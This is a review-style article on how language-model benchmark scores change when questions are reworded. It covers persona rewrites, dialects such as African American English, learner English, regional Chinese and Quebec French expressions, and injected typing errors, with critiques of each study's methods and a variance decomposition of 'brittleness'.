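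### Real and simulated changes in ranking

On the rewritten tests, most of the ten models moved by only one or two places in the ranking. A few moved by three or four, but the strongest models generally stayed at the top and the weakest at the bottom. Truong and colleagues point out that they had chosen models of very different ability, which makes the ranking hard to change.

They therefore simulated a more crowded contest with the official DS-1000 leaderboard. Depending on the personas, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14. The simulation changed one model's score but left its rivals at their published scores. A model that drops from 50 to 45 will fall below every rival between those scores, unless the rivals drop as well. So the simulation mostly shows how closely packed the leaderboard is, not that rewording every model's test would reorder it nearly as much.

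### The personas that did badly throughout

Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks, which is too many to be a coincidence. Depending on the benchmark, between 7% and 20% of personas met the six-model condition. If results on the three benchmarks were unrelated, at most $1200\times0.07\times0.20\times0.20\approx3$ personas would be expected to meet it on all of them.

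The attributes are even less likely to be an accident. Each attribute belongs to only one persona in twelve, but two attributes account for thirteen of the fourteen personas in the published list. Eight have less than a high-school education and five are elderly (nine and four in the article's text). The last is a native English speaker from a small town. Interests and occupations mattered less. For Llama-3-8b on CosmosQA, changing the attribute of a single base persona shifted accuracy by up to 12 points, while accuracy across the 100 base personas without attributes had a range of 9 points.

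The researchers also measured the language of the CoQA texts:

| | Best personas | Worst personas | SAE rewrite | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level (US school grade) | 11.5 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Words per sentence | 19.8 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Nouns, share of words | 29% | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| Verbs, share of words | 16% | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| Hedges per text ("may", "roughly") | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 1.83 |

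Truong and colleagues associate high scores with academic, noun-heavy prose and low scores with simpler, more hedged prose. Yet the original passages are nearly as simple as the lowest-scoring personas' versions and contain more hedges. Unless the models also struggled with the originals, simplicity and hedging cannot fully explain the low scores. The table also shows a weakness in the SAE baseline, which controls for the act of rewriting but is not neutral in register, since it raised the reading level by about three school grades.

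According to the article, the rewriters had instructions to use correct American English with no grammatical errors. If they had followed such instructions, the gaps would reflect only register, not dialect or error. But the prompt in the appendix requires only text that an English-speaking audience will understand, and the phrase "talks English good" is not Standard American English. Register is probably still the main difference, since nothing in the prompt calls for dialect or mistakes, but some nonstandard grammar is mixed in.

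### Style or lost information?

The strongest evidence that the personas had a real effect is the agreement between different models' scores. The researchers correlated the scores of each pair of models over all 1,200 personas and found a correlation of 0.84 on CoQA, 0.44 on DS-1000 and 0.07 on CosmosQA. On CoQA, a persona that lowered one model's score usually lowered the others' too, which random error would not produce.

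All the models read the same rewrites, so if some rewrites lose facts needed to answer the question, the models' scores will correlate strongly even if none of them has trouble with the style. For example, if Gemma, writing as a person with little education, replaces "Shanghai" with "China", every model will miss a question about the city. The correlation shows that some rewrites are harder than others, but it does not show whether the wording or the missing facts made them harder.

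The correlation on CosmosQA is only 0.07, which corresponds to about 0.5% of the variance, so a persona's effect on one model is almost useless for predicting its effect on another. Truong and colleagues suggest that each model has its own way of reasoning about everyday situations, but chance differences between personas would give the same result. Correlating a single model's persona scores on two halves of the questions could help separate these explanations, because only a lasting sensitivity would appear in both halves. Under either explanation, apart from a few personas at the very bottom, the CosmosQA results don't support the idea that some writing styles are hard for models in general.

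CoQA's scoring may add to the gap. It measures the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and the similarity in meaning between the two. The stored answers still use the vocabulary of the original passages, so a model that reads about a tablet and answers "tablet" gets no credit for word overlap if the stored answer is "iPad", and probably only partial credit for similarity. A model will therefore tend to lose the most marks on personas that replace the most words, however well it understands the text.

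Even the failure the researchers chose to print is debatable. The model was asked for the first phrase the narrator learns and answered "ni hao", Chinese for "hello", while the stored answer is "thank you". "Thank you" is the first of her new phrases, but in both versions of the story she could already say "hello".

Word overlap does not affect DS-1000, which has the largest relative gap, but its rewrites are hard to check. A programming task depends on exact details, such as column names and the form of the output, that a paraphrase can easily damage. It is also unclear what it means for a problem description to entail a program. The check matters most on this benchmark but has the least support there, because the trial with falsified answers used only CoQA.

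### Can models imitate the way people write?

Truong and colleagues describe their study as a test of how models respond to the models' own assumptions about language, and do not claim that real elderly or less educated people write like the personas. If those assumptions are wrong, the drops in score may still expose a weakness, but they cannot predict what will happen to any group of users.

Nieth and colleagues compared human and model language, including text from both of the models that did the rewriting. They counted 67 grammatical features and computed a distance between sets of texts that is zero only when their feature distributions are identical. Two samples of human text from the same register were at most about 0.0025 apart. No model came that close to human text, and spoken conversation was among the hardest registers to match. In conversation, the models sounded less personally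 involved than real speakers. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. The models wrote new texts instead of rewriting existing ones, so the evidence about rewriting is indirect. *Catch Me If You Can?*, a 2025 study in which models imitated more than 400 real authors, similarly found that the imitations were closer in news and email than in informal blogs and forums.

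Models tend to exaggerate a social group's style when the prompt names the group. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, gave four models, including GPT-5, the opening words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions and had them write the rest. They compared the results with the real continuations on 94 features. When the prompt didn't name the writer's socioeconomic status, the models adapted little to the style of the opening. When it did, all four used shorter words than real Reddit writers when imitating lower-status writers, and longer words when imitating upper-status ones. On some other features, Mistral and Qwen changed their style in the wrong direction.

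The researchers inferred status from topics such as household poverty or sailing, so they may have mislabelled some writers. They also suggest that models imitate upper-status writing better, but they base this on a smaller test with Gemma alone. The exaggeration also appears in the age experiment by Arora and colleagues, where the rewrites for people under 20 use "totally" 753 times.

A persona description that omits writing habits has the opposite problem. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote 800 prompts using several kinds of description and had a model judge whether each rewrite matched the persona's intended style.

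| Description | Length in words | Style matched | Request preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| PersonaHub format | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Profile with some detail on writing style (SynthPAI format) | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Full profile with typing habits (PersonaFactory) | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The rewriter had no way of knowing which specific habits the judge was looking for, so the PersonaHub format could score low even if the text changed. The low score still helps explain why interests and occupations mattered so little in the benchmark study, while "less than high school-educated", from which a rewriter can guess how someone uses language, mattered a great deal.

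Adding more detail introduces other errors. In the PersonaFactory corpus, only about three in four messages kept exactly the same request under a stricter check. One seed prompt was a request for situations that call for quick decisions, but the version rewritten for a policy adviser on asylum was about asylum cases instead. When Doan and colleagues added their style profiles to existing personas, the rewrites contained greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real messages. Limiting each message to two such markers made the rewrites more natural.

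Another option is to specify measurable writing habits. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, had ten models play customers in conversations with support agents. Some prompts described a type of person, and others set levels for features such as hedging, politeness and message length. When prompts used descriptions, an automatic comparison of style barely distinguished the personas. Setting feature levels made the personas easier to distinguish for most models, though newer and stronger models were not consistently easier to steer. The researchers add that matching the specified style did not make the customers sound natural.

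Models playing users are too tidy and polite by default. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of human turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users'. *TRACER* (2026) also found general-purpose models too tidy, but a model trained specifically to simulate users produced far more of the typing errors and unfinished sentences found in real customers' messages. So a rewritten benchmark can leave out the terseness of real messages or overdo a few stereotyped markers.

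For the personas that did worst, exaggeration seems more likely. The reading level of their CoQA texts was 3.5 school grades below that of the personas that did best. In the Reddit posts that Bassignana and colleagues collected, the lower-status and upper-status groups differed by only 0.14 of a grade on a similar measure, and the survey of 1,000 chatbot users found only modest differences in style between classes. Retold stories and Reddit posts are different kinds of text, and education is only one part of status, but a difference 25 times as large still suggests that the rewriting models reproduced a stereotype.

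## Benchmark questions in dialect and second-language English

Linguists have described the grammar of many dialects in detail, so researchers can produce test questions in a dialect without relying on a language model's imitation of it. They can pay speakers to rewrite the questions, or have a program or a language model apply the recorded rules. Speakers are expensive and may change more than the grammar. Applying the rules costs little enough to cover dozens of varieties, but it misses any feature that nobody has recorded.

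### Questions rewritten by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English (which they call African American Vernacular English) to build ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks, each in a standard and a dialect version. The set has 314 programming tasks, 300 maths word problems, 362 logic questions and 240 planning questions, which ask how quickly someone can finish a list of steps when some steps can be done at the same time.

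The speakers had to make each question sound natural in the dialect without changing numbers, units, names or code. For example, "John is raising money for a school trip" became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". Speakers with a background in computer science handled the programming tasks. A second speaker edited each version for naturalness, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that the essential information was still there. GPT-4o then compared each original with its rewrite three times. The researchers inspected the pairs it rejected every time and sent faulty ones back to the speakers. The speakers did not represent the whole community. All eleven who gave personal details were aged 23 to 35 and had university degrees.

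Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Six of the models, with the percentage of questions they got right:

| Model | Standard | Dialect | Standard, told to think step by step | Dialect, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
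| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 70.6 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 47.2 |

Without the step-by-step instruction, the average score over all 13 models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Llama-3-8B was the only model whose drop was not statistically significant. Among the stronger models, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, had the smallest drop.

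About 80% of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. With a prompt to think step by step, its score on the dialect versions of those questions rose to 66.2%. That prompt adds no facts about the task, so most of the questions GPT-4o lost must still have contained the necessary information after they were rewritten in dialect. GPT-4o may have skipped the intermediate steps more often when the request was in dialect.

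The speakers rewrote the test's instructions as well as its problems, which makes some of the losses less relevant to real use. For example, the programming tasks require a particular function name. GPT-4o treated one dialect version of that requirement as a general remark and did not use the name, which makes the automatic tests fail even if the code works and the person who asked for it could use it. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on the dialect versions (92.0%) than on the standard questions (68.0%). A change in how it presented its answers is a more likely reason than a change in its arithmetic.

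Human rewriting can also damage a question. In one problem that Lin and colleagues use to illustrate GPT-4o's confusion, a man sells "4 fewer boxes of apple pie" on Saturday than on Sunday. In the dialect version, he then sells "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. The researchers blame the model for misreading the second figure, but the printed question, read literally, contradicts itself, because Sunday's sales can't exceed Saturday's by both 4 and 15.

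### Controls for unfamiliar wording

Any unusual text might lower a model's score, whether or not it is in dialect. Lin and colleagues measured how unusual the questions were by their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the words less well. For Llama-3.1-70B, the perplexity was 9.4 on the standard questions and 17.5 on the dialect versions. They then replaced, deleted and added characters and words in the standard questions until their perplexity was higher than that of the dialect versions.

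At similar perplexity, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on dialect than on the garbled standard text, but the smaller Phi-3-Mini did not. Random deletions can remove information that a question needs, so the garbled text should have been harder. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the two larger models' lower scores on dialect.

As another control, a rule-based program inserted features of African American English into the standard questions. Scores generally fell as it inserted more features, but for four of the five models tested, even the most heavily altered questions lowered scores less than the speakers' versions did. Phi-3-Mini was again the exception. Lin and colleagues conclude that rules miss much of what makes the dialect hard for models, such as its idioms. For example, the speakers often wrote that the model should "wrap up" its answer where the original has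 "encode", a substitution no grammatical rule would produce.

Measurements in *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also suggest that rule-made dialect stays closer to the standard text than real dialect does. Similarity in meaning, as scored by a model, was above 0.98 between rule-made dialect and its standard original, 0.92 between real African American English tweets and their human-written standard versions, and about 0.41 between unrelated texts. However, the tweets and the rule-made texts came from different sources, so the method of rewriting may not be the only reason for the difference.

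The extra harm from human rewriting could also come from changes unrelated to dialect. Speakers rephrase whole sentences, add fillers and occasionally make mistakes, while the program changes only the grammar. ReDial has no third version in which people reworded the questions but stayed in standard English, so it lacks the kind of baseline that Truong and colleagues used in their persona study.

Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both the dialect and standard versions, but dialect scores with rephrasing were still lower than standard scores without it. Dialect speakers would also pay for the longer responses.

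Yang has since run a modified ReDial on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and members of the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The modifications included rewording the instructions and checking the questions for correctness, which addresses two of the weaknesses above. Every family still did worse on the dialect versions at every size tested, but the 2024 models' scores are a poor guide to how large the gap is now.

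### Rules for 38 varieties

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used rules to produce 38 versions of each of six benchmarks. No one has paid speakers to rewrite benchmarks on that scale. Eighteen of the versions are in dialects, such as Irish and Appalachian English. The rules for the dialects come from an atlas by 84 linguists that records how common each of 235 grammatical features is in each variety, and the researchers used only the features it marks as pervasive.

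The other 20 versions imitate English learners with ten different first languages, each at the basic and intermediate levels of the European scale of language proficiency. A model first replaced difficult words until at most 15% of a question's vocabulary was above the learner's level. It then removed grammar that learners at that level have not yet mastered and added errors typical of speakers of the first language. The researchers identified these errors by running a grammar checker over learners' essays and comparing how often speakers of different first languages made each one.

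GPT-4 turned every feature into a guideline with a test and an instruction. For dialects that use "she" for objects, the test is whether the sentence has a pronoun that refers to an object, and the instruction is to replace that pronoun. Gemma-2-27B applied the guidelines one at a time in random order. After each change, Llama-3.3-70B checked whether the question had kept its meaning, and the change was dropped if it hadn't. One rewritten maths problem begins "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank".

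Three people with academic-level English checked whether 25 of Gemma's rewrites followed the guideline and kept the meaning, and they approved 23. Llama's checks were less reliable, as human reviewers found that roughly one in six of the rewrites that passed them had lost the original meaning. A specialist in second-language learning and native speakers of Spanish and French approved the lists of features, but Lee and colleagues do not report asking speakers or learners whether the finished questions sounded like their own English.

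Seven models took the rewritten tests. These are the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini on five of the six benchmarks, averaged over the varieties in each group:

| Benchmark | Original | Dialects | Basic learners | Intermediate learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 97.0 | 96.3 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.1 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.4 | 94.2 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
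| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 79.4 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 85.6 | 74.9 | 43.6 | 42.9 |

On every benchmark except WinoGrande, each model's average over the dialects was no more than 3.4 points below its original score. One model's 6.6-point improvement on HellaSwag is probably due to a problem with its original run, since every other model did slightly worse on the dialect versions.

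The small losses partly reflect how little the rules changed the questions. In GSM8K, 45% of the questions in the African American English version and 80% in the version for south-east England are identical to the originals. Lee and colleagues note that models did relatively well on the English of south-east England and badly on that of Newfoundland, and suggest that the amount of training text is part of the reason. But the Newfoundland version of GSM8K has about 4.3 changes per question and the south-east England version has 0.2, so ranking varieties by difficulty partly ranks them by number of changes. This is also true of the learner versions. At the basic level, models did best on questions for French and Italian speakers, which have about 1.2 changes each in GSM8K, and badly on those for Arabic and Turkish speakers, which have more than three.

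### Information lost in beginners' English

The learner versions lowered scores much more, but the largest drops, on WinoGrande, are also the least believable. Each WinoGrande question offers two candidates to fill a blank, so guessing would score about 50%, yet all seven models averaged below that on the learner versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to about 45%, which appears to be the source of the article's headline figure, a drop of up to 46.3%.

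A model that cannot understand a question should score near 50% by guessing between the two candidates. Scores fell well below that probably because the prompt allowed "none of the above", which is always wrong here. For example, an invented item might read "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too big", with "vase" and "box" as the candidates. If the rewrite calls the vase a "glass thing" and drops "because", a model may reasonably answer that neither candidate fits.

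On the original GSM8K questions, the seven models scored between 91.1% and 96.4%. On the basic learner versions, six of them averaged between 74.9% and 76.7%, and the seventh averaged 71.9%. If the questions were merely harder to read, the models' scores would probably differ more. Such similar scores suggest that perhaps a fifth of the questions can no longer be answered by anyone. Checking whether the models failed the same questions would help test this, as would giving those questions to people.

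The rewriting process could have allowed such losses. Llama was instructed to ignore missing prepositions when checking meaning, but a preposition can change the answer to an arithmetic problem. Without their prepositions, "the price rose by $5" and "the price rose to $5" both become "the price rose $5". One published example reduces "twice as many cars as Robert" to "twice many car Robert", which a reader can still work out, but it also turns "20% of these ones" into "20% this one".

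The researchers left out any question whose vocabulary they could not simplify enough, including many on professional law. Only 52% of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, remained at the basic level, compared with 85% at the intermediate level. The published original scores appear to cover the full benchmarks, so the original and simplified scores are for different sets of questions.

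Rewriting for beginners therefore very likely removed information, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the simpler words, because no version of the test simplified the vocabulary and left the grammar alone. Real beginners may leave out or blur the same facts, but they might also describe the problem another way, add an example or paste in the original text. They also make typing errors, which these versions leave out. The large losses are good evidence that these particular rewrites are hard to answer, but weak evidence about what happens when a learner asks a question.

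### Different rewrites of the same exam

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted MMLU into African American English by giving a language model 11 grammatical rules with examples and having it rewrite whole questions. Native speakers preferred its output to an earlier converter's in 74% to 79% of comparisons and rated it 7.97 out of 10 for realism. However, the speakers judged sentences that GPT-4 had generated for the evaluation, not exam questions.

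| Accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and technology | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| MMLU, social science | 85.3 | 71.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| Big-Bench-Hard, logical reasoning | 63.8 | 62.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo lost about 11 points on MMLU as a whole when the questions were rewritten in African American English. On the Trans-EnV version of MMLU in the same dialect, a different and mostly newer set of models had results ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.1. The rewriting also differed a great deal. Trans-EnV applied an average of 1.1 rules per question, checked each change and left 38% of the questions untouched. A single figure for the effect of African American English on MMLU would therefore mean little without a description of how the questions were rewritten.

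Lost information may again explain part of the 11-point gap. When Zhou and colleagues converted their questions back into standard English, they measured 93.7% agreement in meaning with the originals. They also tested a combination of prompts, such as asking the model to answer as an expert teacher or to recognise the dialect. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 71.8% to 78.8% on the dialect questions, but only from 82.5% to 83.6% on the standard ones. The prompts could not restore missing facts, so more than half of the original gap was probably due to how the model handled the wording. The remaining 4.8 points could come from either cause.

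Zhou and colleagues also found that all seven models explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in dialect. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, explanations of dialect questions scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher, depending on the model. The score for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5. Explanations of dialect questions also used more pronouns, more words about social life, positive emotions and the senses, and fewer words that express certainty.

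The researchers regard the simpler language as a likely sign of bias. Simpler explanations are not necessarily worse, and many users would welcome them, but the models responded to dialect as if it were a request for less academic language, which nobody in this experiment had made. Every model also gave more varied answers to the dialect versions of 100 MMLU questions, which each model answered ten times. GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracy was 76% on the dialect versions and 88% on the standard versions. A user who asks a question only once would not notice the simpler language or the variation in answers.

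### Understanding a dialect and writing it

The tests so far use dialect in the question but do not assess the dialect of the answer. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) examined both by further training three small open models on Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first trained the models on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English, then on sample answers, and finally to prefer answers in dialect.

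The first two stages accounted for most of the change in scores on tests with dialect input, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The last stage barely affected those scores but visibly changed how the models wrote, so the benchmarks alone would have shown almost none of its effect.

One method in the last stage rewarded a model for using many features from the linguists' atlas that Trans-EnV also uses. Its answers had the most features by automatic count, but in direct comparisons judges picked them as the most dialectal less often than those of the other two methods. This is also a reason to be careful with rule-made benchmarks, since a text can contain many recorded features of a dialect without sounding like it. The human evidence is limited, however, because two people per variety judged the output of one model, and they often disagreed, especially about Australian English.

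De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, found a similar split in commercial models, using 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at identifying features of the dialect. When asked to write the next turn of each conversation, all the models used less dialect than the human speakers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning used the least. A model's success with questions in dialect is therefore weak evidence of whether it can answer in that dialect for a user who wants it to.

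### Regional meanings in Chinese and French

For some users, the difficulty comes from local meanings of words. In Malaysia and Singapore, the Chinese phrase for "kick a ball" can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,607 multiple-choice questions about such expressions from native speakers in five regions. Each question gives a scene and possible interpretations, more than one of which may be right.

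| Accuracy | Mainland China | Taiwan | Malaysia | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 58.1 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 42.7 |
| People | 85.6 | 83.4 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Each region has its own questions about its own expressions, whereas ReDial presents the same question in two wordings, so these differences are not register gaps. Question difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for the 29-point gap between Taiwan and Singapore, because people did only about four points worse on the Singapore questions than on the Taiwan ones. GPT-5.1 came within five points of people on the questions from mainland China but was 22 points behind them on those from Singapore.

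*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in French. Of 111 models, 66% did significantly worse on idioms from Quebec than on idioms from metropolitan France, and 9% did better. Here too, the two sets contain different test items rather than rewordings of the same ones. A model that would pass any test of rewritten grammar may therefore give a user in Montreal or Singapore a wrong answer because it cannot interpret a local expression.

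## Typing errors and other surface noise

Typing errors are easy to study because a short program can add them to any benchmark at any rate, and the results can be compared with those on the original questions. But this method does not measure how often people mistype or which errors they make, and the tests differ widely in the error rates and types they use.

### Four families of change

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran the broadest of these tests at Meta and revised the results in October 2026. They made 15 kinds of change to existing benchmark questions, in four families:

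- Word-level changes: typing errors, deleted function words such as "of", split words, merged words, and two kinds of extra spacing.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

Only the word-level changes resemble hasty typing. Padding a question with five quotation marks before and after it tests how a model handles odd formatting, but it isn't a register, because nobody writes that way.

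Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the changes preserved meaning. It examined 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest types of change (typing errors, deleted function words, split words and merged words) and found five whose meaning had changed. In some of these, the program had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that related two quantities. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it.

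This check is lenient because the judges saw each altered question beside its original, which makes garbled words easy to recognise. Someone who saw only the altered text might understand less of it than the judges did. By default, the program gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error. *perturber* (2026), a tool with 68 ready-made text changes, also checks whether each change preserves meaning, and that check exposed two defects in the tool's own code.

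### Losses by family

The main experiment tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA (difficult graduate-level science questions). The table shows six of the models, with accuracy on the original questions in percent and losses in percentage points. Except in the typing-error column, each loss is for the most harmful change in its family.

| Model | Original | Typing errors | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
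|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Typing errors lowered every model's score by 4 to 9 points. Random runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score more than misspellings did. GPT-5 looks weak partly because it was run with minimal reasoning. At that setting, it scored below Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, even on the original questions.

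The article's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from putting quotation marks around the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The scoring program accepts only an answer inside a particular tag, so the model probably often failed to produce an answer the program could read. *perturber* quotes a maximum loss of 12% from an earlier version of the work. Such a maximum depends heavily on which models and changes the researchers include, and this one provides almost no information about users.

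Paraphrasing the questions lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models scored higher. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle rewording well, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The neutral rewrites in the persona study raised the reading level by about three school grades, so a model asked to reword a question may well make it read more like edited prose. The small losses are therefore weak evidence that casual wording is harmless.

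Programming tasks show another problem with automatic noise. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, word-level changes reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. A stray space in a user's chat message would rarely cause this, because the message would seldom contain the code itself.

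### Changes in ranking

A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two neighbours was enough to count. The correlation between the old and new rankings on each benchmark averaged 0.82 for typing errors and 0.63 for added line breaks. When the prompt included worked examples, the correlation for typing errors rose to 0.95.

Noise can easily reorder models on one benchmark, but in this experiment it hardly affected their order when the six benchmarks were averaged. With typing errors, the six open models kept the order they had on the original questions. When the two commercial models were included, the only change was that Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Qwen3-32B. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports preliminary signs of unstable rankings when legal questions contain typing errors.

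### Separating difficulty from wording

An average drop in score can hide many changed answers, because a new wording may correct some answers and make others wrong. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variation in a model's scores into a part due to item difficulty and a part due to wording.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the share of item $i$'s wordings that it answers correctly, and $p$ the share over the whole table of items and wordings. Each mark's distance from the overall average has two parts:

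$$Y_{ij}-p=(p_i-p)+(Y_{ij}-p_i).$$

Now square both sides and average over the table. The product of the two parts drops out, because $p_i-p$ is the same for every wording of an item and the deviations $Y_{ij}-p_i$ add up to zero within the item. Since the marks are only 0 or 1, the variance of the whole table is $p(1-p)$ and the variance within item $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $n$ items,

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

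The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total. Here is an invented example with four items in four wordings:

| Item | Original | Typing errors | Padding | Paraphrase | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, $p=0.5$ and the total variance is 0.25. Item difficulty contributes $(0.25+0+0+0.25)/4=0.125$, and wording contributes $(0+0.25+0.25+0)/4=0.125$, so brittleness is 50%. The register gap would still be zero, because the model scores 50% in every column. The gap measures only the net loss, while brittleness measures how often answers change in either direction.

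In the real data, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures don't measure how much of a model's ability users lose. They also include the effects of padding and the other artificial changes, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of changes would raise them.

### Why the wording share is an upper bound

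Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Suppose a model answers item B correctly in half of its runs, whatever the wording. A single run of each wording could easily produce the row 1, 0, 0, 1, and the formula would count all of that variation as an effect of wording.

Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly in wording $j$. With many wordings, the measured wording part is approximately

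$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_j(q_{ij})}_{\text{effect of wording}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}_j\,[q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})]}_{\text{chance between runs}}\Big).$$

The chance term is never negative, so the measured share is an upper bound on the effect of these particular changes. Running every prompt several times would separate that effect from chance. Romanou and colleagues assume chance is negligible because their settings should make a model repeat its answers.

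Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found otherwise. They ran the same unaltered questions twice through five open models. Even without random sampling, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is twice the variance due to chance. That variance was therefore about $0.075/2=0.0375$. At an accuracy near 60%, the total variance is 0.24, so chance would account for about 16% of it. Brittlebench used different models and software, so this is only a rough guide, but 16% is a substantial part of a brittleness score between 25% and 50%.

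### How many errors, and where they fall

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of typing errors. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then it fell quickly. With an error in every word, losses on school arithmetic reached 30 to 40 points. By default, Brittlebench puts errors in about half the words, so its results apply to extremely careless typing. Several errors in one word did more harm than the same number spread over several words, since readers can usually use context to recover a word with one wrong letter.

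Some features of casual typing have little effect on model performance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 models with reasonable scores on clean text, all-lowercase text did no measurable harm, omitting punctuation did almost none, and misspellings did the most. The model with the best score on clean text lost nearly nine times as much from misspellings as a closely related model, so clean scores were a poor guide to robustness. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Korean, too, wrong or missing letters within a syllable did more harm than missing spaces.

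The position of an error can matter more than the number of errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped adjacent characters in one word out of ten, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 84.5% to 56.9%. Across four open models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it did not.

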